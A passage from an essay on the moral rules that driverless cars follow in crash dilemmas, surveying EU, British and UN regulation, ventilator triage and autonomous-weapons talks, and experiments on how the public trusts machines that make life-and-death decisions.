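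The regulation is in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised it by adding detailed rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, but did not change its clauses on life and death. It also explains why few cars have had to follow those clauses so far. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year under the EU scheme, and the 2026 revision began lifting this limit only for self-parking.

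### Britain's careful and competent driver

British lawmakers have concentrated on how safe driverless cars should be overall. When the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked for views on a safety standard, every respondent agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions divided beyond that. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that the law require a minister to decide on and publish a standard.

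The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. A car passes its "self-driving test" if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. The minister judges this, guided by a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with them than without.

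The Department for Transport began consulting on a draft of the statement in June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the minister expected the full framework by late 2027.

None of the draft's ten principles addresses whom to save, but the sixth comes closest to dilemma cases. Under it, cars should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group, and should "minimise the potential for harm" when risks do occur.

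In the brake-failure case, hitting the wall is the least harmful option if harm is measured by deaths. A passenger could object that a fleet programmed to choose the wall puts a disproportionate risk on passengers as a group. Whether she is right depends on how often such crashes happen and how much safer the car makes her otherwise. If the car halves her total risk of death, she is still better off, even though the rule puts her at a disadvantage in rare cases.

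The comparison with a careful and competent driver doesn't settle the case either. Such a driver checks her brakes and slows down near crossings, but if the brakes fail anyway, what she does in the next second has little to do with care or competence.

When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the benchmark in a consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents thought the benchmark was too low, while others doubted the cars could meet it. The current government has kept it despite this disagreement, partly because the UN uses the same one. It also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, but decided that small early fleets would produce too little data to show whether the cars had met the target.

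### The UN's global rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless cars, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month, but one of the two instruments the forum had approved would take longer.

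The first is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides how much of this regulation to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. A country that decides it can't put the regulation into law must give its reasons in writing.

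Both instruments require a manufacturer to keep an audited safety management system, present a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how its cars perform on the road. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these procedures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's representative said her country was basing its own regulation on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

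The draft global technical regulation of January 2026 also has general requirements for driving, which the law firm Sidley quotes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A driverless car must not cause a collision, and if it can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". In the brake-failure case, what this requires depends on whether severity means the jolt to the car or the number of deaths. Hitting the wall would jolt the car far more, but hitting the pedestrians would kill three times as many people. Counting deaths is more sensible, but the quoted requirement doesn't define severity.

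UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane-keeping (available in the legal database Lexploria), requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. Read literally, the rule does not require a car to swerve into a wall, because that would be another collision.

The drafters accept that some crashes are unavoidable. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would no longer list a collision as an automatic example of failing to meet the requirements, since a road user may suddenly appear in front of the car. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs show that in October 2026, after the vote, Japan proposed examining whether software that uses a single AI model for the whole driving task needs its own requirements, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions.

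The United States had no federal regulation of this kind when Sidley wrote, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. Its list of possible chapters includes roadworks and crashworthiness but not dilemma cases.

The German, European and British texts probably all allow a car to hit the wall if that saves three people. They agree less if the victims are different.

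| Text | One pedestrian or one passenger | One child or one pensioner | A dog or the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethical rules, 2017 | Leans towards sparing the pedestrian | May not choose by age | Save the passenger |
| German law, 2021 | Open | May not choose by age | Save the passenger |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Open, but may not put the passenger first | May not choose by age | Save the passenger |
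| British draft principles, 2026 | Open | No principle on age | Save the passenger, by implication |

### Rationing ventilators

Hospitals faced a similar question in spring 2020, when doctors feared they would run out of ventilators. Some hospitals already had guidance, and professional bodies elsewhere wrote theirs within weeks.

| Guidance | Main basis for choosing | Role of age |
|---|---|---|
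| New York State, 2015 | Chance of survival, estimated from organ failure | Being under 18 can break a tie |
| Italian intensive care doctors (SIAARTI), March 2020 | Chance of survival and years of life to be gained | An age limit might become necessary |
| German intensive care doctors (DIVI), March 2020 | Chance that intensive care will succeed | Not a criterion by itself |
| NICE, the English guidance body, March 2020 | Likely benefit, with a frailty score for assessment | Enters through frailty, which is commoner in old age |

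All four start from the patient's chance of benefiting from treatment, but they differ on age, as people do in surveys about cars. NICE had to amend its guidance within days, after disability groups pointed out that a frailty score could count against a young person with a stable disability who needed daily help but had a good chance of survival.

Germany has tried hardest to put such rules into law. Several people with disabilities and chronic illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might rank them last if intensive care ran short. In December 2021 the court ruled that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect disabled people from discrimination in that situation. It accepted a patient's chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion. It let parliament choose between rules about whom to treat and rules about how to decide, such as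 requiring more than one doctor to take part.

Parliament did both in late 2022. The new section 5c of the Infection Protection Act allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. It ruled out age, disability, frailty and long-term life expectancy as criteria. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. If a patient still had a chance of survival and wanted treatment, doctors could not take away their ventilator to give it to someone with better prospects.

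This last ban was very controversial among doctors. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20% chance of survival, a new patient would have an 80% chance on the same machine, and each will die without it. Moving the ventilator raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.8, but the law forbade it. The ban's supporters could appeal to something like Foot's distinction, since taking a ventilator from someone looks more like harming him than declining to give him one does.

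Doctors challenged section 5c, and the Constitutional Court declared it void in a decision of September 2025, published that November. The judges found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. They held that the 16 states are responsible for rules of this kind. The ruling did not reject short-term survival as a criterion, and the duty to protect disabled people still stands. Germany lost its national rule because the wrong parliament had passed it, not because society was too divided to agree on one.

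Software played only a small part in these choices. The usual score for organ failure rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and a doctor can add it up on paper. The guidance left the decision to medical staff. The EU's AI Act will similarly require human oversight of software for emergency patient triage, because it classes such software as high-risk.

Transplant services rely much more on software. Since 2018 the British transplant service has used a formula to rank patients for most livers from deceased donors. The formula predicts how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without the transplant, and gives priority to the patient who would gain the most time. A 30-year-old who might gain 40 years gets credit for only the first five, and critics have complained that younger patients do badly under the formula. The software determines which patient is offered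 a liver, though a surgeon can still decline it for the patient.

### Autonomous weapons

The law of war already contains rules about whom a weapon may kill. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not target civilians. They may harm bystanders only if the harm they expect is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out this test but gives no permitted number of bystanders per target, and commanders judge each case. Anyone who wanted software to apply the test would have to supply a number, much as Geisslinger and colleagues' formula needs weights.

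Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. An expert group later had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. At the end of 2025 it was negotiating a draft but had no treaty.

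The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Few governments have opposed resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, but these resolutions aren't binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed them by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in November 2025. Russia opposed all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

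Some of the dispute is about values. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it unacceptable to leave a decision to kill to a machine. Some governments share that view, while others think a machine would be an improvement if it hit the right target more reliably than a soldier does.

Definitions matter at least as much. China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. To count, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict them. Governments that favour a treaty mostly want it to cover weapons that a commander can switch off but doesn't closely control.

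Military interest probably explains most of the major powers' resistance. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient, and it is developing these weapons, as is the United States. The American vote changed within a year, after a new administration took office. The three resolutions weren't identical, but Americans' moral views about killing are unlikely to have changed that much from one autumn to the next.

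### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

On roads, governments have mostly agreed on what cars may not do and how manufacturers must prove their cars are safe. They have left open which of two people a car should hit. This is close to an incompletely theorised agreement, since supporters of the bans can agree on them without sharing a moral theory.

But the pattern has exceptions. The EU's clause on passengers and pedestrians rules out one of the two main decision rules for dilemma cases. Hospital guidance goes further and ranks patients by their chance of survival, and the liver formula ranks them by name. Hospitals may find this easier because shortages are routine in transplant medicine, so refusing to choose would visibly waste organs. Driverless cars rarely face such dilemmas, so legislators can leave them out of the law for years before anyone notices.

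For weapons, by contrast, governments share general principles but had not turned them into a specific ban by the end of 2025, even though most of them wanted negotiations to go further. This isn't good evidence for premise 3, because weapons treaties and vehicle regulations are agreed under different procedures. Governments that object to a UN vehicle regulation don't have to apply it, and the rest can go ahead without them. In a forum of 60 countries, it would take 13 objections to stop a vehicle regulation but only one to stop a weapons treaty.

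## What it means to trust a machine with a life

Most of the rules that governments have written for driverless cars leave open which of two people a car should hit. According to premise 4 of the argument, this gap should make the public distrust the cars. Testing this requires a way to recognise distrust, and sales figures can be misleading. One person may refuse to buy a driverless car only because of its price, while another who rides in one every day may lack trust because they suspect that its maker would cover up a crash.

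### Trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness

Psychologists most often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a machine when she acts on the assumption that it will work, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as something people decide case by case. Acceptance is willingness to use a machine, buy it or allow it in public. A machine or its maker is trustworthy if it deserves trust.

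Each of these can occur without the others:

- A pedestrian relies on a robotaxi without trusting it if she crosses in front of it because there is no other way to her bus stop, and watches it nervously until she reaches the pavement.
- A councillor accepts driverless cars without trusting them if she votes for a trial because she wants to find out whether they are safe.
- A taxi driver trusts the cars without accepting them if he thinks they drive better than he does and campaigns for a ban to save his job.
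- A car is trustworthy without being trusted if it hardly ever crashes but people are still afraid of it.
- A driver trusts a car that isn't trustworthy if he falls asleep while software that can only keep the car in its lane is steering.

In experiments, how much people rely on a machine can also differ from how much they say they trust it. Everett and colleagues describe a study in several countries whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about as much after advice from either.

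In their early surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues asked people how likely they were to buy a car, which measures acceptance rather than trust. Someone who refuses to buy a casualty-minimising car may trust it completely to do what its maker says, which is to kill her if that saves more people.

### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it takes. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance in how people react when they are let down, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but she may feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother. Baier thought this was because trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, and nobody relies on the goodwill of a clock. On this view, a passenger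 can rely on a driverless car but can't trust it. If the car crashes, only the people who wrote and sold its software could have betrayed her.

Critics of Baier's account, including the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, argue that people can trust others without assuming any goodwill, as they arguably do with strangers. Relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

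Russell Hardin instead based trust on self-interest. He thought people trust someone when they expect him to look after their interests because he wants the relationship to continue. A regular customer could trust a robotaxi company this way, because the company wants her to come back next week. A pedestrian has less reason to trust it, since she pays the company nothing. Like Baier's account, Hardin's doesn't cover trust in the car itself, because a car doesn't want anything.

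Philosophers disagree about whether the concept of trust applies to machines. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake, and warns that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to think of software as human. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an opposing theory by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and hold that artefacts have obligations that come from their functions. On this theory, a car designed to carry people safely would be untrustworthy if it often ran red lights, even though it has no motives. *Honesty and Its Limits* questions whether a tool can have obligations. That doubt seems reasonable, because people don't think a faulty kettle has wronged its owner, even if they say it ought to switch itself off.

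Ordinary people seem less troubled by the idea of trusting a machine. In one study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Premise 4 is about how the public will react, so it only requires that people have this attitude, even if philosophers would call it a mistake. The dispute matters more for who should answer for a death. If nobody can really trust a car, a complaint about betrayal has to go to its maker or to the regulator who approved it.

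### Performance, morality and three parties to trust

Performance trust is the belief that a machine will do its task safely and reliably, while moral trust is the belief that it or its makers will act on acceptable values. Suppose a pedestrian knows that a car is programmed to put its passengers first and that its software never fails. She has complete performance trust in the car, which is why she is afraid to walk in front of it. She might approve of the rule another car follows but lack performance trust in it because its cameras miss people in dark clothes.

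She may also trust one party and not another:

| | Performance | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Will it see me at night? | Does it give my life proper weight? |
| Maker | Can its engineers find the faults? | Would it admit to a fault that hurts sales? |
| Regulator | Do its inspectors understand the software? | Does it put the public before the industry? |

Premise 4, which is mainly about the right-hand column, would matter little if people judged cars only by how well they drive. Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, in which performance predicted trust in every category of AI. Performance mattered relatively more for automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. By contrast, people strongly disapprove of using autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral than soldiers, even though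 they could be more efficient.

### How much a car's integrity counts

In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov (2022) tested whether people care about a car's morality as well as its driving. They ran four studies with a total of 3,937 people in the United States. The first, with 455 people, found that trust helped predict support for policies favourable to driverless cars after allowing for other attitudes, such as perceived risks and benefits. Trust explained only three percentage points more of the variation in support than those attitudes and people's backgrounds already did.

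In the second study, 1,691 people rated the competence and integrity of driverless cars and their manufacturers on seven-point scales, as well as how likely they were to use such a car. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for the car's competence was associated with 0.37 points more willingness to use it, and an extra point for its integrity with 0.31. The corresponding figures for the manufacturer were 0.17 for competence and 0.01 for integrity. When 853 other people answered the same questions about airplanes, the plane's integrity made no significant difference.

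These people may not have been judging the car's morals. One of the two integrity statements was "I would trust the AV [autonomous vehicle] to do the right thing", and someone could agree with that because they expect the car to brake in time. The other statement, about the car's "good intentions", is more clearly about morals but rather odd to ask about a car.

The last study was an experiment with 938 people. Each person read one of eight messages that described either the car or its manufacturer as high or low in competence and high or low in integrity. High integrity meant being open and caring about passenger safety and the public interest.

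People who read the high-integrity messages were more supportive of driverless-car policies (4.02 versus 3.77 on a six-point scale) and more willing to use the cars (4.76 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). These effects are small, accounting for about 1% and 2% of the variation in the answers. They were similar whether the message was about the car or the manufacturer, so the near-zero figure for manufacturers in the second study doesn't prove that people don't care whether a carmaker is honest. Praise for the car's competence raised policy support by 0.45 points and willingness to use the car by 0.60, while praise for the manufacturer's competence had no significant effect.

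Hurst and Sintov conclude that competence matters mainly when integrity is low, but their tests found no significant interaction between the two. The experiment suggests that moral trust has some effect on acceptance, but no message mentioned a decision rule, and "caring about passenger safety" could describe a car that puts its passengers before everyone else.

### Disliking the decider

People may also object to a machine making such decisions at all, whatever rule it follows. Bigman and Gray tested this in nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In most of them, participants from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a computer making a life-changing decision, then rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it. Each row of the table comes from a separate study that recruited about 240 people.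 The last column gives the gap between the human and computer ratings in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Decision | Human | Computer | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
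| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

(Bigman and Gray give 1.26 for the drone strike, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 1.17.)

People rated a computer that chose surgery and saved the child about the same as a doctor who chose surgery and lost the child. Their aversion to computers making these decisions therefore can't come only from expecting computers to decide badly. Bigman and Gray found that the aversion was statistically linked to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. But when they gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but no more acceptable as a decision-maker.

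Better performance had more effect, at least when participants could compare the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But when each participant rated only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. Out of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and four wanted the computer to decide. When a driverless car is about to crash, there is no time for a person to decide with a computer's advice.

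The driving question compared a familiar situation with a new one, because few people had been in a driverless car in 2018. Still, *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) again found that participants thought it less permissible for AI to make the decision than for a human driver. Some philosophers would agree with them. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. This objection is stronger against a computer that decides parole than against a driverless car, because the human driver whom the car replaces often has no time to decide anything.

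This aversion is a problem for premise 4. Participants disliked the computer's role even though nobody had told them about any dispute over its decision rule. If the public reacts the same way, some distrust would remain even if every country adopted the same rule.

### Three ways from an unsettled rule to distrust

Premise 4 doesn't explain how the lack of a shared standard would lead to distrust. It could happen in at least three ways, and each would need different evidence and a different remedy.

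The simplest explanation for distrust is that the car's rule clashes with a person's values. A pedestrian who thinks every life counts equally might stop trusting the cars in her city if she learns that they put passengers first. To test this, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen people about different rules, then measure their trust in the car separately from their willingness to buy it. They would also have to separate values from self-interest, since a passenger may reject a rule only because it endangers her. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), 34 participants found a car's choice far more acceptable when it matched their own. But they were judging individual choices, and people can disapprove of one choice and still trust the car in general.

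If clashing values cause the distrust, settling the rule may not help. Suppose 60% of a country wants a rule that minimises casualties and 40% wants one that protects passengers. While carmakers are free to choose, a buyer in the minority can look for a car that follows the rule she prefers. Once parliament imposes the majority's rule, every car follows a rule she rejects. This distrust would disappear only if people came to agree about the rule.

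People may instead distrust the cars because they can't find out what the rule is. For example, a passenger might ask the company what its cars would do if the brakes failed, and be told only that safety is its highest priority. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare people who know the rule with people who know only that the company keeps it secret, and find out whether passengers wonder about the rule before a survey brings it up. The remedy would be for companies to publish their rules, which wouldn't require a shared standard because each company's rule could be different. But publishing the rules might reduce trust if people dislike them. According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether making AI systems easier to understand increases trust in them.

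The third possibility is that people object to whoever set the rule. Someone might accept a casualty-minimising rule from parliament but resent the same rule from a carmaker's engineers. An experiment could test this by keeping the rule the same and varying only who set it. The most informative participants would be those who dislike the rule, because if they trust the car more when an elected body has chosen the rule, a fair procedure can produce trust without agreement on the rule. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) suggests why experts overlook this possibility. It distinguishes a technocratic view, which treats trust as a matter of measurement, from views that connect trust with a social contract or with power. A regulator with the technocratic view might respond to a complaint about who set the rule by publishing more crash statistics.

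### When more trust would be worse

Even if one of these explanations is correct, governments should not necessarily try to make people more trusting. In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill called the goal of having more trust "a stupid aim". She argued that sensible people want to place their trust where it is deserved. A pedestrian who distrusts a car because it would always sacrifice her has understood it correctly, and persuading her to trust it would put her in more danger.

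Hurst and Sintov's experiment shows how easily a machine can gain public trust without becoming more trustworthy. Their messages increased support for driverless cars without making any car safer or its maker more honest. They say it would be misleading to tell customers that a car acts with integrity. They suggest that a car could change lanes to give cyclists more room and tell its passengers that it is doing so out of consideration. Only the lane change would make the car more trustworthy. A manufacturer could add the same announcement to a car that passes cyclists too closely, making it seem considerate.

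Misplaced trust can also make people less careful. Everett and colleagues cite evidence of people trusting AI too much when distinguishing enemy fighters from civilians, and of people feeling less responsible for simulated drone strikes when AI had helped them decide. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026) proposes adding friction so that users have to question the advice before acting on it. A passenger in a driverless car can't do that during a crash, so she needs evidence about how the car drives and whether its maker is honest before she decides to get in. Even good evidence can mislead her. If a recent software update introduced a fault that nobody has noticed, she can reasonably trust the car because of its long safety record, but it no longer deserves that trust.

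## Whether the moral rule a machine follows changes trust in it

If people distrust driverless cars because the cars' rules clash with their values, changing the rules should change their trust. Early surveys were mostly about buying the cars rather than trusting them. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that minimise casualties but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. Several newer experiments measure trust or something close to it, and their results are mixed.

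### The same rule in three countries

In *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) ran one experiment with 300 people in each of three countries, the United States, Mexico and China, chosen to represent the Moral Machine's three clusters. The car either drove itself entirely or only assisted a driver who had to keep watching the road. It followed a rule that either minimised casualties or protected its passengers, and the accidents described were either mild or severe. The researchers randomly assigned the eight resulting versions and then measured performance trust.

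The results in all three countries showed a three-way interaction, meaning that the combined effect of two factors depends on a third. It is easiest to follow as a series of subtractions. The ratings in this table are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7, and follow the American pattern.

| Accidents | Rule | Assisted car | Fully automated car | Advantage of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Passenger-protecting | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
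| Severe | Casualty-minimising | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Mild | Passenger-protecting | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Mild | Casualty-minimising | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

1. In each row, subtract trust in the assisted car from trust in the fully automated one. This gives the trust advantage of full automation.
2. Compare the two rules. With severe accidents, the casualty-minimising rule raises the advantage by 1.3 points. With mild accidents, it raises it by only 0.1.
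3. Subtract 0.1 from 1.3. The result, 1.2, is the three-way interaction. It would be zero if the severity of the accidents made no difference to what the rule does.

In the United States and Mexico, the casualty-minimising rule increased the advantage of full automation when accidents were severe. In China it did so only when accidents were mild, and it undermined trust when they were severe.

It makes sense that the rule matters more in a fully automated car, because in a partly automated one a driver watching the road can overrule the software. It is more surprising that a rule about whom to protect changes how reliable people think the car is. Perhaps they assume that a company that has considered pedestrians has also taken care with the brakes. Or they may feel that a car that drives its passenger into a wall isn't working properly.

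The size of these effects is uncertain. Each version had only 37 or 38 readers per country, so by a rough calculation the interaction had to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Experiments that can detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find. But chance alone would rarely produce a significant result in all three countries, so some effect probably exists.

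It is unclear whether culture explains the contrast. One country can't represent a whole cluster, and the Moral Machine's clusters hardly differed on whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, which is the choice that separates these two rules. But if the contrast is real, a single worldwide rule could raise trust in one country and lower it in another, which would be a reason to let countries set their own rules.

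### Choosing between whole cars

Car buyers also care about price and safety. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose among cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, who is liable for an accident, whether the algorithm can be personalised, and whether the car protects the driver or the pedestrian.

The researchers analysed the choices with a mixed logit model. It assumes that each person gives every attribute a weight, and that a car's score $V$ is the weighted sum of its attributes. With two cars, the probability of choosing car A is

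$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

If A scores 1 and B scores 0.4, for example, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 65% of the time. "Mixed" means that the weights can differ from person to person. The model estimates the average weight of each attribute and how much that weight varies between people.

The rule for whom the car protects had no significant effect on people's choices. A lower accident probability made a car substantially more attractive, as did holding the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver. Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers put measurable safety and institutional accountability ahead of "abstract ethical logic".

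That conclusion may be too strong, because the average weight can also be near zero when two groups have opposite preferences that cancel out. There are signs of such a division in Korea, where men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver.

The liability result is easier to interpret. A passenger in a driverless car isn't driving, so she has good reason to object to a legal system that makes her pay for what the software does. Legislators can also remove that liability without deciding whom the car should hit.

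### How both results can hold

The American, Mexican and Chinese participants rated their trust in a car, while the Korean participants chose a car. A person can trust one car more and still choose another because it is cheaper. Country differences may also matter, since Teychenié and colleagues found that a rule's effect can reverse between countries, and they didn't study Korea.

The rules also differed. A casualty-minimising car protects whichever group is larger, so it sometimes saves its passengers. The Korean cars protected either the driver or the pedestrian, and the attribute didn't include the number of people at risk. Someone who would give up her life for ten pedestrians but not for one could reasonably find neither Korean car attractive.

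A moral rule can affect trust in particular situations yet have no effect on average. In China, the casualty-minimising rule raised trust when accidents were mild and lowered it when they were severe. If the two effects were about equal, an average that ignored severity, as the Korean finding does, would show no difference.

Respondents in Korea also had more to consider besides the rule. Teychenié and colleagues varied only three things about the car and its accidents, including the rule, so people were bound to notice it. In the earlier Chinese experiment on robotaxis, people learned the fleet's rule and were more willing to ride if it put passengers first. Kim and colleagues' respondents had to weigh the rule against the price and the chance of an accident. That is more like an ordinary purchase than like the week after a notorious crash, when the rule might be all that anyone is discussing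 about the cars.

### When any rule lowers confidence

Most people who ride in a driverless car have never been told its rule. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, compared people's attitudes with and without a stated rule. They asked 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio, Texas, how confident they were that driverless cars are safe and how likely they were to ride in one. The same people then answered again for cars following each of four rules:

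- always put pedestrians first
- put passengers first if the pedestrian is breaking the law
- put pedestrians first if they are children
- put pedestrians first if they are more numerous

In San Francisco, each of these rules lowered both confidence and willingness to ride. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median fell from 3 to 2 each time. The share of people very unlikely to ride rose from 8% at the start to 23% for a car that always put pedestrians first, and to 15% for one that put passengers first when pedestrians broke the law. In San Antonio, where people started out less confident, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

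This suggests that announcing a rule may not win trust. Even a rule to spare the larger group, which most people favour in surveys, made San Franciscans less confident. Self-interest may be part of the reason, since none of the four rules always protected passengers.

But the rule may not have caused the fall in trust. To state a rule, the researchers had to mention a crash in which somebody gets hurt, and that alone could lower anyone's trust. Without a comparison group that read about the crash but not about any rule, the study can't show whether people disliked these particular rules or were just disturbed by the thought of being run over.

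### Machines that count lives

People may also judge a machine's character by the rule it follows. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies on software that gives moral advice, with 2,604 participants. People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they trusted advisers of either kind less if they recommended harming one person for the greater good.

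One explanation is that people look for loyal partners, and a friend who would sacrifice anybody to save more people might sacrifice them. Another is that someone who weighs each case separately is harder to predict than someone who follows simple rules. Unpredictability should be less of a worry with a car, because its maker could publish the rule and testers could check it.

Results for cars seem to differ. Myers and Everett cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which a driverless car faced a dilemma like Thomson's switch case. Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it sacrificed one person to save others, whether it was a car or a human, although they trusted humans more overall. The results may differ because steering away from a larger group seems less cold than recommending that someone be pushed off a bridge.

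Myers and Everett also found that even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser. If people feel the same way about self-driving cars, a popular answer to the brake-failure case won't reassure them about how the cars will decide in other cases.

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which Zhang and Zhao had 447 people chat with a custom-built chatbot about stress. The chatbot was either warm, with emojis, or formal and efficient. It then answered a moral dilemma by either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm. Participants attributed slightly more moral feeling to the chatbot that accepted the harm, perhaps because they took its answer as concern for the people it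 would save.

The chatbot's manner had little effect by itself. In dilemmas where nobody would die, people tended to find the warm version more trustworthy. In life-or-death dilemmas they credited the formal version with more moral agency and feeling, especially when it recommended sacrificing one person to save several. This doesn't necessarily contradict Teychenié and colleagues' Chinese result, in which the casualty-minimising rule undermined trust when accidents were severe. Believing that a chatbot can reason about morality is different from trusting it, and discussing a sacrifice with a chatbot doesn't put the user in physical danger, as riding in a self-driving car can.

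### How the car explains itself

The way a car describes a dilemma may affect trust even if the options stay the same. In a virtual-reality experiment by Yoo, Park and Kim, 48 people sat in a car heading for a sudden sinkhole. They had five seconds to choose whether to go straight and die, turn right towards three pedestrians, or turn left towards an oncoming vehicle carrying two people. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025), participants trusted the system more when its voice warned that going straight was dangerous than when it said that turning right could "save everyone".

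The researchers attribute this to the difference between a message about preventing harm and one about gaining something. A simpler explanation may be that people trusted the car less because the second message was misleading, since turning right put three pedestrians in danger.

People also trusted the car more and were more willing to buy it when the person inside kept the final decision. This fits the preference for a human decider in Bigman and Gray's studies, but a car with working brakes and five seconds to consult its passenger would usually have time to stop.

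Everyday driving often raises the question of whether a driverless car may break a traffic rule. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on manoeuvres such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. Participants blamed driverless cars more, and trusted them less, than human drivers who did the same illegal thing. Seeing a car use discretion could make people more or less accepting of driverless cars in general, depending on the outcome. A flexible rule could therefore gain trust most of the time but lose it after one bad outcome, even if the decision was sensible.

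### Judging a decision and judging who made it

Whether people seem to distrust machines as moral decision-makers depends partly on how researchers ask. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) used two methods on the same 529 people, mostly students in seven countries.

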